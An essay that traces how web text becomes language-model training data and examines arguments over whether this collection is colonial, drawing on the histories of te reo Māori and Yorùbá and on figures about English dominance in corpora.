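# Colonial dynamics in language data for AI: whose language, knowledge and labour are represented

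## How language becomes training data, and the colonial history behind it

Language models, the software behind chatbots and machine translation, learn from text, and speech recognisers learn from transcribed recordings. A corpus is a body of text or recorded speech collected for study or training, and most large corpora come from the public web. People all over the world write this material, but companies, universities and foundations in a few rich countries do most of the collecting and make most of the choices about what to keep.

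Critics call this arrangement colonial because, they say, outsiders take material without asking, sort it by their own standards, pay people little to label it and sell the product back. Some of their opponents want more languages collected, and others think the word "colonial" is wrong. The dispute rests on facts about how sentences end up in a model and what colonial governments, schools and missions did to the languages under their rule.

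### From a sentence to a score

Suppose a woman in Ibadan writes *Ọkọ mi ra ọkọ̀* ("my husband bought a car") on her blog in Yorùbá. Yorùbá, a language of south-western Nigeria and neighbouring Benin, distinguishes words by pitch. Its spelling uses accents to mark pitch and puts a dot under some vowels. *Ọkọ* is a husband, *ọkọ̀* a vehicle, *ọkọ́* a hoe, and plain *oko* a farm. If her keyboard has only English letters, she will type *Oko mi ra oko* and trust her readers to work out the meaning.

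Writers control only part of the first stage, getting their language online. *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (Held, Harris and colleagues, 2023) traces who acts at each step of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Before a language can appear online, its speakers need an internet connection, a keyboard that produces its letters and an encoding that assigns a number to each character. They also need a reason to use the language there. The size of a language's existing online community predicts its presence on the web better than its number of speakers does, and a blogger who wants readers may well choose English.

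Next, a crawler has to find the page. A web crawl is an automatic copy of many web pages, and the best-known crawls come from Common Crawl, an American nonprofit that the entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. It has about 18 staff, is funded mainly by Elbaz's family foundation, and publishes a crawl of more than two billion pages roughly every month. Its software ranks addresses by harmonic centrality. A site's score is the sum, over all other sites, of one divided by the number of links it takes to reach it from each of them, so a blog that few sites link to scores low. The crawler also follows robots.txt, a file in which a site's operator can tell crawlers to stay out. On a hosted blog, that operator is usually the hosting company, not the writer.

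These choices matter because so many developers start from the same archive, Common Crawl. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, calls it arguably a foundational building block of language models. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation count in which at least 64% of 47 models from 2019 to 2023 had trained on filtered versions of its data. In December 2024, Common Crawl began inviting speakers of languages other than English to suggest web addresses to crawl, so the woman in Ibadan could contribute some if she hears of the invitation.

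After a crawl, people have to sort the text. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) documents each step that a team mostly from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, took to turn 96 crawls into a 20-terabyte corpus with 1,868 combinations of language and script. The team began with language identification, software that guesses the language of a text. The usual tools count short runs of characters and return a label with a confidence score between 0 and 1. An older tool has labels for 176 languages, while the one this team chose has labels for 1,880. A page in a language without a label either drops out or gets another language's label. Yorùbá written without its dots and accents loses many of its most distinctive characters, which probably makes the guess less certain. Even the newer tools do badly on web text in many languages, according to *CommonLID*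 (2026), a test of eight of them.

Someone also has to decide how much confidence is enough. Earlier corpora used a single cut-off for every language, 0.7 in one case and 0.5 in another. Penedo's team wanted a cut-off for each language, and settled on this rule:

threshold = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}}

The median and standard deviation are calculated from the confidence scores of documents labelled as that language. To find the rule, the team trained small models on data filtered at different cut-offs and compared their results. The best cut-offs were above 0.8 for Arabic and Russian but around 0.3 for Swahili, where even that low cut-off removed almost 65% of the documents.

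The surviving text then goes through deduplication, which keeps one copy of near-identical documents, and a rule-based quality filter. One rule requires at least two of the language's most common words. Others are based on repeated words or on how many lines end in punctuation. For one group of rules, the team set the cut-off where it would discard 10% of the language's own Wikipedia, so under these rules Yorùbá Wikipedia is the standard for Yorùbá text. They compared ways of setting the cut-offs by training 207 models on nine test languages. Swahili was the only one from sub-Saharan Africa, so Yorùbá was not tested and its settings come from the general method. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a small proportion of their languages, and that pipelines experts build by hand for one language sometimes give better results.

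Annotation is the human work of labelling, transcribing, translating, ranking or writing examples for a model to learn from. For *CommonLID*, volunteers and other contributors marked the language of more than 350,000 lines of web text. For chatbots, annotators write sample answers and rank the model's attempts. Held and colleagues point out that the curators who recruit annotators normally write the guidelines too, so annotators choose labels from a list that someone else drew up.

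During training, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and adjusts the model's numerical weights so that the model predicts each next token a little better. The developer chooses the list of tokens and each language's share of the training data. Speech is processed in a similar way, but it comes from recordings or broadcasters' archives instead of web pages, and a transcriber has to write down what the speaker said before most systems can learn from it.

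Finally, developers score the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items. For speech, the usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Benchmarks also influence how training data is filtered. Penedo's team tried 197 tests in their nine languages, kept the 84 that gave a steady signal, and judged every filter by benchmark scores. The people who write benchmarks therefore have some say over which sentences survive the filter, and many tests in languages other than English are machine translations of English ones.

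To see where these decision-makers work, Held's team sorted research papers by stage and by the authors' institutions. At the main conference for annotated data, over 60% of papers came from Europe and about 0.5% from Africa. Among papers presenting new models, 0.28% came from Africa and 0.33% from South America, although the two continents together have 16.4% of internet users. None of the 97 papers on deployed systems came from sub-Saharan Africa or South America. The method is rough, because the team inferred location from things like email addresses, the data conference belongs to a European association that has held it outside Europe only once, and companies deploy many systems without publishing papers. But the gaps are too wide to be explained entirely by these flaws.

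### Colonialism, settler colonialism and coloniality

Colonialism is one people's control and exploitation of another's land, labour and institutions, as in Nigeria under British rule, which ended in 1960. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism* notes, however, that writers often use the word only for places where Europeans settled in large numbers, and use "imperialism" where a foreign government ruled without much settlement, as in most of Africa. Critics of language technology generally use "colonial" for both.

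In settler colonialism the newcomers stay, take the land and build their own state, so they keep the land even if the home country withdraws. The historian Patrick Wolfe described this as a structure rather than an event. New Zealand is a standard case. In 1840 Māori outnumbered Europeans there by more than a hundred to one, according to the Waitangi Tribunal (1986), which investigates alleged breaches of the treaty made that year between the British Crown and Māori. By the early 1860s the two populations were about equal. By 1896 the Māori population had fallen from well over 100,000 to about 42,000, and Europeans have been the majority ever since.

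Coloniality is the set of hierarchies that colonial rule created and that outlast it. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, from whom the term comes, argues in *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality* (2007) that the conquest of the Americas sorted the world's people by "race" and distributed work along the same lines, with wages for some and serfdom or slavery for others. Most colonies later won independence, but the ranking persisted. It also covered knowledge and language. The conquerors first repressed conquered peoples' ways of producing and recording knowledge, while taking whatever was useful to them in mining and farming. Then they imposed their own forms of expression. Eventually they hardly needed force, because European culture gave access to power and people wanted that culture for themselves or their children.

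The philosopher Maldonado-Torres, in *On the Coloniality of Being*, distinguishes colonialism from coloniality most sharply. Under colonialism, one nation's sovereignty rests on the power of another. Coloniality is a long-standing pattern of power over culture, labour and knowledge that continues without a colonial administration, in books, in the criteria for academic performance and in how people see themselves. English in Nigeria would be an example, since the country became independent from Britain in 1960 but students there still need English to get into university. Both writers tie coloniality to the European conquests that began in the Americas, so they do not apply the concept to the aftermath of every empire.

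### Te reo Māori at the school gates

Te reo Māori, the Māori language, fared better in the early colonial period than after schools began to restrict it. Missionaries taught in it and translated the Bible into it, many settlers spoke it, and after 1852 the new parliament recorded its proceedings in both Māori and English. The Native Schools Act of 1867 then required teaching in English where practicable, as the NZ Herald recounts, and in the first quarter of the twentieth century teachers punished children for speaking Māori even in the playground.

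One elder after another told the Waitangi Tribunal that they had been physically punished at school for speaking Māori. The education department replied that it had never had such a policy. Sir James Henare, a former commander of the Māori Battalion, said that in that case there had been "an extremely effective gentlemen's agreement". He described going into the bush as a boy to cut the cane for his own beating. Teachers had to log every physical punishment and the reason for it, yet researchers have found no entry for speaking Māori, according to Re: News' *What it feels like to have your reo beaten out of you*. The Tribunal relied on the number and consistency of the witnesses, and concluded that the punishment was at the least a widespread practice, though many teachers sincerely believed they were helping.

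The linguist Bruce Biggs told the Tribunal that 90% of Māori schoolchildren could speak the language in 1913, 26% in 1953 and under 5% in 1975. The steepest losses came after the harshest years at school, and punishment alone does not explain them. Families moved to the cities, where the government deliberately scattered their homes among the suburbs, and radio, television and cinema were almost entirely in English. Many parents stopped speaking Māori to their children because they remembered their own schooldays and could see that English led to jobs. A school inspector had told Henare's class that English was "the bread-and-butter language". The parents' choice resembles the last step in Quijano's account, in which people adopt the rulers' language for the benefits it brings.

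Māori parents began to reverse the decline themselves. Their preschools, which used only the Māori language, grew from one group in 1982 to 416 centres with more than 6,000 children within three years. The Tribunal found that the Crown had broken its treaty promise to protect the language, and in 1987 an act of parliament made Māori an official language, as Te Tai's *The WAI11 claim* records. The language's standing is still disputed. In October 2025 the Tribunal reported on a government commitment to give most public departments their primary name in English, which RNZ's *Ngāi Te Rangi welcomes Waitangi Tribunal finding on government's te reo policies* (2025) covers.

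### Who wrote Yorùbá down

Government neglect mattered more in the history of Yorùbá than punishment in schools. British policy in Nigeria was never uniform. Omolewa (2013) quotes a direction from Lord Kimberley, a Victorian colonial secretary, that teachers would have to use local languages at first but that the government should do nothing to "stimulate or preserve" them. Yet colonial officials had to pass examinations in Hausa and Yorùbá. The administration wanted the languages for governing but had little interest in their future. Schools elsewhere in Africa were harsher, and *Decolonizing NLP for "Low-resource Languages"* (Ògúnrẹ̀mí, Nekoto and Samuel) describes colonial regimes that punished the use of African languages. *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (Bird, 2020) notes that children in Australia were also punished for speaking Aboriginal languages.

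Missионaries did much of the work of writing Yorùbá down. They needed scripture that people could read, which required an alphabet, a dictionary and a printing press. Samuel Johnson's *The History of the Yorubas* (2010), a reprint of a 1921 book, explains that Roman letters spared missionaries the trouble of learning strange characters before they could start teaching and preaching. The letters then needed dots and accents to represent sounds that European languages lack. The Church Missionary Society, an Anglican body, also produced the first Yorùbá newspaper, from 1859 to 1867, according to allAfrica's *How Lagos Pioneers Built a Vibrant Yoruba Print Culture in the 1920s*. In Lagos, independent printers ran the presses from the start, but until the early 1900s they printed mostly in English, by then the language of government and secondary schooling.

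Held and colleagues write that until the twentieth century European scholars, often with the support of colonial regimes, led the institutions that studied non-European languages. This is generally true, and their leadership could do damage. Ògúnrẹ̀mí and her co-authors describe how missionaries tried to merge several Kiswahili dialects into one standard that reflected their own perspective more than the speakers'. Yorùbá fits the pattern less well, because Samuel Crowther, who wrote its early grammar and dictionary, was himself Yorùbá. He had been enslaved, then gained his freedom in Sierra Leone and received a mission education. The Church Missionary Society published his *Vocabulary of the Yoruba language* in London in 1843. Missionaries and scholars in Europe, Freetown and the Yorùbá town of Abeokuta jointly developed the spelling that came out of this period.

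One direct link between mission linguistics and present-day corpora is the set of codes used to identify languages. Penedo's team identifies each language by a three-letter code from an international standard. SIL International, a Christian organisation that began in the 1930s by training Bible translators in linguistics, maintains those codes.

### Keyboards and character codes

Computers brought a new ranking of scripts. ASCII, the American character code of 1963, has room for 128 characters, and its only letters are the unaccented ones of English. Other scripts were poorly supported for years, and Held and colleagues describe how many people had to spell their languages in Latin letters to write them online. Missionaries had already put Yorùbá and Māori into Latin letters, but ASCII has neither the Yorùbá dots nor the macrons that mark long vowels in Māori. Unicode, the later code that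 covers nearly all scripts, only partly solved this. It has no single code for *ọ̀*, so software must combine codes to form the letter, and two files can store the same word differently.

Programmers have since written software that restores missing Yorùbá accents. Ògúnrẹ̀mí and colleagues report that it improves results on standard tasks without additional text, because the existing text is better. Large companies were also slow to offer services in African languages. A 2012 UNESCO report, which Held's team quotes, found that Google supported thirty European languages, one African language and no Indigenous language of the Americas or the Pacific. Support has widened greatly since then, and four-fifths of internet users now live outside Europe and the British settler states. But Penedo's corpus draws on crawls from 2013 onwards, so pages from the years of weak support are still in the training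 data.

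## The claim that data collection is colonial, and the objections to it

Critics who call AI's data collection colonial make two claims that need different evidence, and many critics make both at once. The first is that recording human life for profit is a new form of colonialism, which can affect anyone. The second is that AI preserves the hierarchies colonial rule created, and so does most harm to the people colonial rule harmed.

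### Everyone's life, or the old ranking

The first claim is known as data colonialism. Couldry and Mejias (2019), two media scholars, defined it in a talk at Harvard as an emerging order that appropriates human life so that companies can continuously extract data from it for profit. In an article of the same year, *Making data colonialism liveable*, they insist that they are not using "colonialism" as a metaphor. Historical colonialism seized land, resources and labour, and the profits made industrial capitalism possible. Data colonialism, they argue, seizes a new resource, human life, and prepares the next stage of capitalism. The companies they say are doing this include Google, Facebook, Alibaba, Baidu and data brokers. Arun (2025), in *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, reviews their later book, *Data Grab*, and explains that the book presents data colonialism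 as a "new colonialism" parallel to the historical one, rather than as a literal comparison.

The second claim applies coloniality to software. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), two of whom worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, call the result algorithmic coloniality in *Decolonial AI*. They look for it in automated decisions that reinforce existing subordination, in cheap labour and risky experiments, and in rules that a few rich countries write for everyone. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, which tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain.

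Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, draws on both ideas. Like Couldry and Mejias, she describes companies that treat human behaviour as raw material "free for the taking". But the harms she lists fall on particular people. Kenya's biometric identity scheme, for instance, required documents that some ethnic and religious minorities had long struggled to obtain. She criticises the business model of large technology monopolies, not AI as such, and praises an AI model for diagnosing cassava disease built by a Kenyan researcher and her team.

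The difference matters most for people who are hardly online. If the wrong lies in turning life into data, an office worker in Ohio who spends ten hours a day on her phone suffers far more of it than a farmer near Ibadan who speaks only Yorùbá and has never used the internet. If it lies in an inherited ranking of peoples and languages, the farmer is worse off, because the services that reach his district will work in English and he had no part in designing them. The remedies also differ, because someone worried about the office worker will want companies to collect less data, while someone worried about the farmer may want them to collect more Yorùbá, or want Yorùbá speakers to do the collecting.

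Couldry and Mejias write in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2022) that data extraction can happen anywhere, but that its consequences are particularly malign where it meets the legacy of historical colonialism. Their theory fits language data awkwardly, however, because they developed it mainly for the traces people leave while shopping, travelling or working. A blog post is something its writer made and chose to publish, and its appearance in a corpus does not show that anyone has reorganised the writer's life to produce data.

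Coloniality fits better, and it can apply within a coloniser's own language. Held and colleagues use African American English as an example. Slaveholders forced Africans to give up their languages for English and barred them from writing, so few older texts exist in the variety that developed. Researchers have since gathered posts by Black social media users without asking them, and several studies have found that classifiers wrongly flag this English as hateful more often than other English. Counting languages would not reveal any of this, because the speakers are Americans who speak English.

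### The argument, premise by premise

In November 2026 the Māori technologist Amber Craig gave a compact version of the case at the Indigenous Tech Summit. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports her warning that if Māori keep giving data to companies that do not care about them, the value will go offshore, and the companies will "sell it back to our own people" with a promise to tell them about their own knowledge and ancestry. Written out as an argument, the case has five premises:

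1. Collectors take material without permission.
2. The value gathers somewhere else.
3. Products made from the material return on the taker's terms.
4. The community it came from loses control of it.
5. These features are what made colonial extraction wrong.

If all five are true, the collecting is wrong for the same reasons as colonial extraction.

Couldry's main objection is that data is taken without permission, as when a crawler copies a blogger's page in Ibadan without asking her. He told Axios for *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* (2026) that taking data because it is "just out there" is a "deeply colonial act". The obvious counterargument is that she published the page for anyone to read, and that search engines have copied pages like hers for decades. But a search engine sends readers to her blog, while a language model can answer their questions without mentioning it,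 and permission to read does not obviously include permission to train. The claim that data is taken without permission is therefore fair for most crawled text, but false for recordings that volunteers knowingly donate. It is harder to assess when the material belongs to a whole people, as in the dispute over te reo Māori in OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, because one speaker's permission may not be enough.

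**Value.** Ownership is easy to trace in some parts of the industry. In *Dialogues in Data Power* (2024), the sociologist Clément Le Ludec examines firms in Madagascar, a former French colony where low-paid workers prepare data for French AI companies. Of 48 companies offering digital services in the country's tax-free zones, French entrepreneurs own 26 and Malagasy citizens own nine. The value of text is harder to trace. A model's revenue cannot be divided among the sentences it learned from, and Yorùbá is a very small part of most training data. The blogger's neighbours may also gain from a free translation tool. Yorùbá speakers can end up better off even if the profits go to California, so this premise shows that the gains are divided unequally, but not necessarily that speakers lose.

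Birhane argues that imported software leaves African countries dependent and holds back local products. She cites an estimate that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses, with local programmers mostly writing add-ons. The figure comes from a campaign group's web page and predates today's language models. Since then developers have released many models and corpora that anyone can download and change, including the one Penedo's team built. These weaken the premise considerably but do not remove it, because a free model still needs expensive chips. Most models are trained on graphics processors, and Held and colleagues found that China and the United States accounted for over half of the use of these chips in recent papers on language processing. A developer in Lagos who cannot afford them has to rent access from a foreign company, at its prices and under its rules.

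**Control.** Yorùbá speakers have never controlled what other people do with their language, any more than English speakers have, so they may have little control to lose over an ordinary published sentence. The loss is much clearer for knowledge that a community deliberately restricts. Michael Sherbert, a fellow at Queen's University in Canada and an Algonquin of Pikwàkanagàn First Nation, told Axios that some Indigenous knowledge is private on purpose. Once someone has put a ceremony online and a model has learned from it, its keepers cannot easily take it back. Sherbert also worries that models' answers increasingly shape how people understand their own culture and history. A community can lose influence over that understanding even if every word in the corpus was already public.

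The first four premises describe exploitation in general, so the argument as it stands can show that some data collection is wrong without showing that it is colonial. Suppose a record company in Nashville uses a local songwriter's songs without permission, keeps the money, sells the records at its own price and leaves him no say in what happens to them. The company has wronged him, but hardly anyone would call it colonial.

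One way to close the gap is to add that colonial rule helps to explain why one side can take and the other cannot refuse. The evidence for this is strong in the case of te reo Māori. Decades of restriction in schools helped to leave a small community of speakers, which now has to negotiate with foreign companies over recordings of its elders. The link is weaker for Yorùbá, where it runs through the place of English in schools and universities, and there is no such link for the songwriter. Couldry and Mejias instead locate the core of colonialism in a vision of the world's resources as something a few people are entitled to take, and they find the same vision in the way technology companies talk. Their account covers far more cases, and most of the objections are aimed at it.

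### Copies, maps and the Doctrine of Discovery

If dispossession means losing a thing, copying data does not dispossess anyone. Unlike a colonist who takes a field, a crawler that copies a blog leaves the owner with the original, and a thousand companies can copy the same page without using it up.

Defenders of the colonial reading reply that colonial governments also copied things, and that the copies gave them power. Craig's workshop traces present-day data systems back through the surveys of Māori families and land after 1840 to the Doctrine of Discovery. Under that doctrine, which grew out of fifteenth-century papal decrees, Christian rulers claimed rights over lands that non-Christians already inhabited. A survey does not itself take land, but a government can use the resulting map to divide, sell and tax it. Irene Fubara-Manuel, also in *Dialogues in Data Power*, gives an example from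 British India, where the official William Herschel took the handprint of a Bengali road contractor, Rajyadhar Kōnāi, in place of a signature on a deed. The print later reached Francis Galton, who developed the science of fingerprinting, and states now use fingerprints to control migrants from former colonies.

The comparison with Discovery holds in that both involve someone declaring that what other people live on or live by is open to claim. Birhane sees such a declaration in Facebook's 2016 project to map the population of most of Africa from satellite images. In her view, the company assumed an authority over knowledge of the continent that nobody had granted it. The comparison fails in that the doctrine existed to settle which European power could exclude the others, whereas crawling a web page excludes nobody. A company excludes others later, when it keeps its dataset and model secret.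 As Arun points out, contract and trade secret law let companies hold exclusive control over data that they gathered freely.

Arun also doubts the comparison with land, because it implies that data already exists in raw form, when somebody has to decide what to record and under which categories. She compares the harm to rebuilding a seafaring town without piers. The people keep their belongings, but the town no longer suits their lives. Her analogy fits Yorùbá written without its accents, or a language without a label, much better than theft does. It also answers the objection about copying, because a bad classification can harm people who have lost nothing. Couldry and Mejias partly agree. They reject the slogan that data is the new oil, arguing that data does not exist until someone organises life to produce it.

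### Colonialism without conquest

The communication scholars Segura and Waisbord argued in 2019 that data companies' methods are not colonialist because they involve no brutal physical violence, and that "data extractivism" is the more accurate term. They added that Latin America's weaker digital infrastructure keeps data collection from spreading there as it has in Europe and North America.

Couldry and Mejias accept that physical violence plays a smaller part now, but don't think this defeats the comparison with colonialism. Historical colonialism also worked through law, administration and supposedly scientific record-keeping, and in their view its methods always varied while its claim on the world's resources stayed the same. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, Couldry grants that nobody threatens us with violence to make us accept terms of service. He sees the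 parallel in how a resource is appropriated, social relations are reshaped to produce data, and the value is concentrated in a few corporations. He and Mejias answer the objection about infrastructure by arguing that American companies are building the connections that will make data collection possible.

The reply on violence is too quick. Colonial law could take land because an army enforced it, and Māori owners could not leave the Crown's authority the way a user can close an account. Commercial data collection at least asks for consent, if only as a formality. Fubara-Manuel argues that colonisation has its own logic, rooted in violence and dehumanisation, and that using the word loosely hides this history. Calzati's *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”* makes a different objection, that Couldry and Mejias treat colonialism as having a fixed essence and neglect its material history.

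These objections are strong against the claim that web crawling is a new colonialism in its own right, but much weaker against the claim about coloniality. To support the second claim, Mohamed and colleagues need to show that a dataset's gaps and categories follow an older hierarchy, and that this hierarchy came from colonial rule. They can do this without finding violence in the dataset.

### What happens to the demand for land

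If data collection is colonial, the remedy ought to be decolonisation, but some Indigenous scholars object to how loosely that word is used. Tuck and Yang (2012), in *Decolonization is not a metaphor*, were writing about education, but their objection applies directly to AI. They had seen academics call for "decolonizing" schools, methods and minds, often without mentioning Indigenous peoples or the land where their conferences were held. In a settler colony, they argue, decolonisation has to mean giving back land, "all of the land, and not just symbolically". When the word covers any improvement to society, settlers can feel that they are decolonising while they keep everything. Tuck and Yang call such evasions "settler moves to innocence", one of which is to treat a change in people's thinking as enough.

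Mohamed and colleagues distinguish territorial decolonisation, which dissolves colonial rule, from structural decolonisation, which undoes its effects on economics, language and thought. They say they are concerned with the structural kind. The distinction makes sense in Nigeria, where British officials have left but English remains. Applying it to New Zealand or Canada assumes that territorial decolonisation is complete there, which Tuck and Yang dispute. The tactics in *Decolonial AI* include more self-critical engineering, learning from the people whom technology affects, and new political communities. All of these could improve software, but a technology company could adopt them all without returning any land.

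Tuck and Yang's argument restricts the use of "decolonise" more than the use of "colonial". Their account of external colonialism includes the removal of plants, minerals, genetic material and "humans turned workers" to enrich the colonisers, and recordings of speech could easily be added to that list. Some Māori also treat data and land as parts of one claim. Craig says that people at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place in the Wairarapa region, are considering how to recover data about their land and water and host it on their own land. This would not meet Tuck and Yang's demand, but it is not presented as a replacement for it.

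### Whether the label denies African agency

The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò thinks the vocabulary of decolonisation does harm. In *Against Decolonisation* (2022), he separates two meanings of the word. In the first, a colony becomes independent and governs itself. In the second, a former colony must discard anything with "even the slightest whiff of the colonial past", including representative democracy and the presumption of innocence (quoted in Rai 2022, *Olúfémi Táíwò, Against Decolonisation*). Táíwò wants to keep only the first meaning. According to African Arguments' *Is it time to abandon decolonisation?*, part of his worry is that talk of decolonising inflates the importance of the West and undermines African agency.

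According to the African Studies Centre Leiden's notice of *Against Decolonisation*, he also requires writers to specify in each case "exactly how colonialism features in the explanation", and why that explanation beats the alternatives. Much writing on AI does not meet this standard. The scarcity of Yorùbá on the web, for example, has several possible causes. British rule made English the language of advancement, but independent Nigeria has run its own schools since 1960, mobile data costs money, and crawlers favour pages with many links. Amharic, Ethiopia's largest official language, is also scarce online for its number of speakers, even though the country escaped European rule apart from an Italian occupation from 1936 to 1941. Poverty and late access to the internet probably explain some of the gap in both countries.

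The history of Yorùbá also supports Táíwò's point about agency. An account in which only missionaries and companies act leaves out Crowther and the Lagos printers. The sociologist Antonio Casilli made a similar complaint about digital labour in 2017. According to Couldry and Mejias, he warned that crude uses of "colonialism" portray formerly colonised countries as unchanging and without agency, and he proposed "coloniality" as a more careful concept.

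Birhane avoids a caricature of the colonial argument by holding African investors, officials and start-up founders partly responsible. But she describes some enthusiasts on the continent as willing to adopt anything "data-driven" blindly, and Táíwò's readers might ask why their judgement should count for less than hers. Mohamed and colleagues warn against dividing the world into the powerful and the oppressed, and recommend economic and historical analysis as a corrective. A Cambridge journal's review, *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò. Against Decolonisation*, calls the persistence of hegemonic structures after independence "scarcely debatable". People can act freely within a hierarchy they did not choose, as the blogger who switches to English for a larger audience does. Táíwò's standard allows colonial explanations but requires evidence for each one. For te reo Māori, the Waitangi Tribunal collected that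 evidence from witnesses.

### A novelist, Irish, and a state with minorities

An American novelist who finds her books in a training set can make nearly every complaint in the five-premise argument. A company took her work without asking, earns money from it and sells a product that may compete with her. Couldry and Mejias would count her among the colonised, and they have applied their thesis to her country in *Data colonialism comes home to the US* (2025). Sceptics argue that if companies treat English-language authors the same way, the cause may be capitalism, or copyright law that was not written for language models, rather than colonialism. Even Sherbert explains the companies' behaviour partly by competition, since consulting Indigenous communities takes time and American firms fear falling behind Chinese ones.

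Couldry and Mejias answer that capitalism itself grew out of colonialism. They draw on the historian Sven Beckert, who places slavery and forced labour at the core of capitalism's history, and they argue that only the conquests after 1492 opened up a new resource as large as data. Even if they are right about capitalism's origins, that does not make every later capitalist practice colonial. Le Ludec also objects that the thesis equates Instagram users with Malagasy workers who process data for 40 hours a week to earn a living. He prefers the terms "data extractivism" or "digital coloniality".

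The difference between the novelist and the blogger in Ibadan is that the novelist has access to a remedy. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office. Stronger copyright would help individual writers in both countries, but it would do little for a language or an oral tradition, which has no single author to register it. The novelist has been wronged, but calling that wrong colonial adds nothing to the description.

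Irish is a harder case to classify. English rule and English-language schooling helped to drive it out of most of the country, and parents stopped passing it on for some of the same reasons as Māori parents. In the 2022 census, about 72,000 people said they spoke it daily outside education. But Quijano's concept fits badly, because the English conquest of Ireland began in the twelfth century, long before the conquest of the Americas. Irish speakers today also have the support of a rich state. Irish is an official language of the European Union, whose translators steadily produce text in it, and Ireland's data protection authority is the lead European regulator for several of the largest American technology companies. The weakness of Irish on the web has a colonial cause, and "colonial" accurately describes the ranking of the languages. But the word is misleading about the present relationship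 between Irish speakers and the collectors, because Irish speakers have far more power over them than Yorùbá or Māori speakers do.

The usual definition of data colonialism applies poorly when a government collects data from its own minorities, because there may be no foreign company and no profit, although Couldry and Mejias do include firms that supply data tools to governments. Another term for this case is "internal colonialism", which Tuck and Yang use for the control of peoples within a nation's borders through schools, policing and prisons. Held and colleagues cite four marks of it: forced entry into the dominant society, destruction or alteration of the group's values, administration by the dominant power, and racism. Capitalism is not on the list, and Tuck and Yang name China's rule in Tibet as a case of colonialism by a communist state.

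New Zealand's historical treatment of Māori is clearly colonial by these criteria. Mohamed and colleagues add a recent example, predictive models for child welfare that they say were aimed first at Māori. Kenya's identity scheme is less clear. It could shut minorities out of jobs and travel, but exclusion by a postcolonial government is colonial only if someone can trace it to colonial rule, for instance to the way British officials classified and documented the population. Otherwise it is discrimination, which is serious whether or not it is colonial. A state can also use a speech recogniser trained on recordings of a minority language either to caption school lessons or to monitor telephone calls. Whether the minority can refuse the monitoring matters more than where the company that built the software is based.

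## Which languages are represented, and how the gap is measured

English has about 18% of the world's speakers, 42% of the pages in Common Crawl and 57% of the data in the text datasets that people have uploaded to Hugging Face. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) compare these figures in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, which examines the records of 554,300 datasets. English is over-represented on Hugging Face by about a third relative to its share of the web, and more than threefold relative to its share of speakers.

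The right comparison depends on its purpose. Someone who thinks language technology should serve everyone equally will compare a language's share of the data with its share of speakers. A company deciding what to build next will probably count internet users instead, which leaves out people who have never been online. Comparing a corpus with the web shows whether its builders changed the balance of languages they found there. A corpus can match the web and still contain very little Yorùbá, because Yorùbá-speaking bloggers who want readers often write in English. Counting research papers measures how much attention scholars pay to a language, regardless of how much text exists in it. Some researchers also give every language equal weight, so that Warlpiri, which a few thousand people speak in central Australia, counts as much as Mandarin.

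### How much of the web is in each language

Even the share of web pages in each language is hard to measure. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) gives figures from Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl and from a survey by the firm W3Techs, which counts websites instead of pages. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, tries to estimate each language's share of the whole web, including pages that crawlers miss.

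| Language | Common Crawl pages | W3Techs websites | OBDILCI estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40.6% | 49.6% | 20.1% |
| Turkish | 1.35% | 1.6% | 1.14% |
| Persian | 0.70% | 0.9% | 0.86% |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 0.6% | 3.65% |

Common Crawl identifies languages with a program that can recognize 160 of them. It runs the program only on ordinary web pages. It counts each page only under the language that the program lists first, so a page that mixes Yorùbá and English may count as English. The program probably misses a good deal of Arabic because of the language's dialects and script, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual models.

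OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) puts Chinese at 19%, almost level with English, and Hindi at 3.8%. These estimates start from the number of each language's speakers who are online, so they will tend to follow speaker numbers. But if they are roughly right, people write far more Arabic and Hindi online than Common Crawl collects, and much of the gap comes from the crawler rather than from what people write. Common Crawl says its data "has always been biased towards English content". Skrenta (2026) reports in *Q2 2026 Update* that the organisation is working on languages often overlooked in large web datasets.

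The dominance of English does not seem to be declining quickly. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports that 49.2% of sites used English in August 2025 and 49.5% did a year later.

### How much of a training corpus is in each language

Developers rarely train on a raw crawl, so the language mix of the finished corpus matters more than that of the crawl. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest public corpora, with about 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. English makes up 55% of it. Using the same tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, the paper counts English as 78% of FineWeb and FineWeb2 together, 38% of Google's MADLAD-400 and 35% of the previous HPLT release.

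All these teams started from web crawls, so the differences come largely from their choices. The way Oepen's team removed near-duplicates probably raised the 55%. For most languages, they removed them across all the crawls, but for English, Russian and Chinese they did so only within each crawl, to save computing time. They would keep one copy of a Basque page that appeared in ten crawls, but might keep ten copies of an English page. Companies seldom publish the language mix of their own models' training data. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* that English made up 93% of the training data for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

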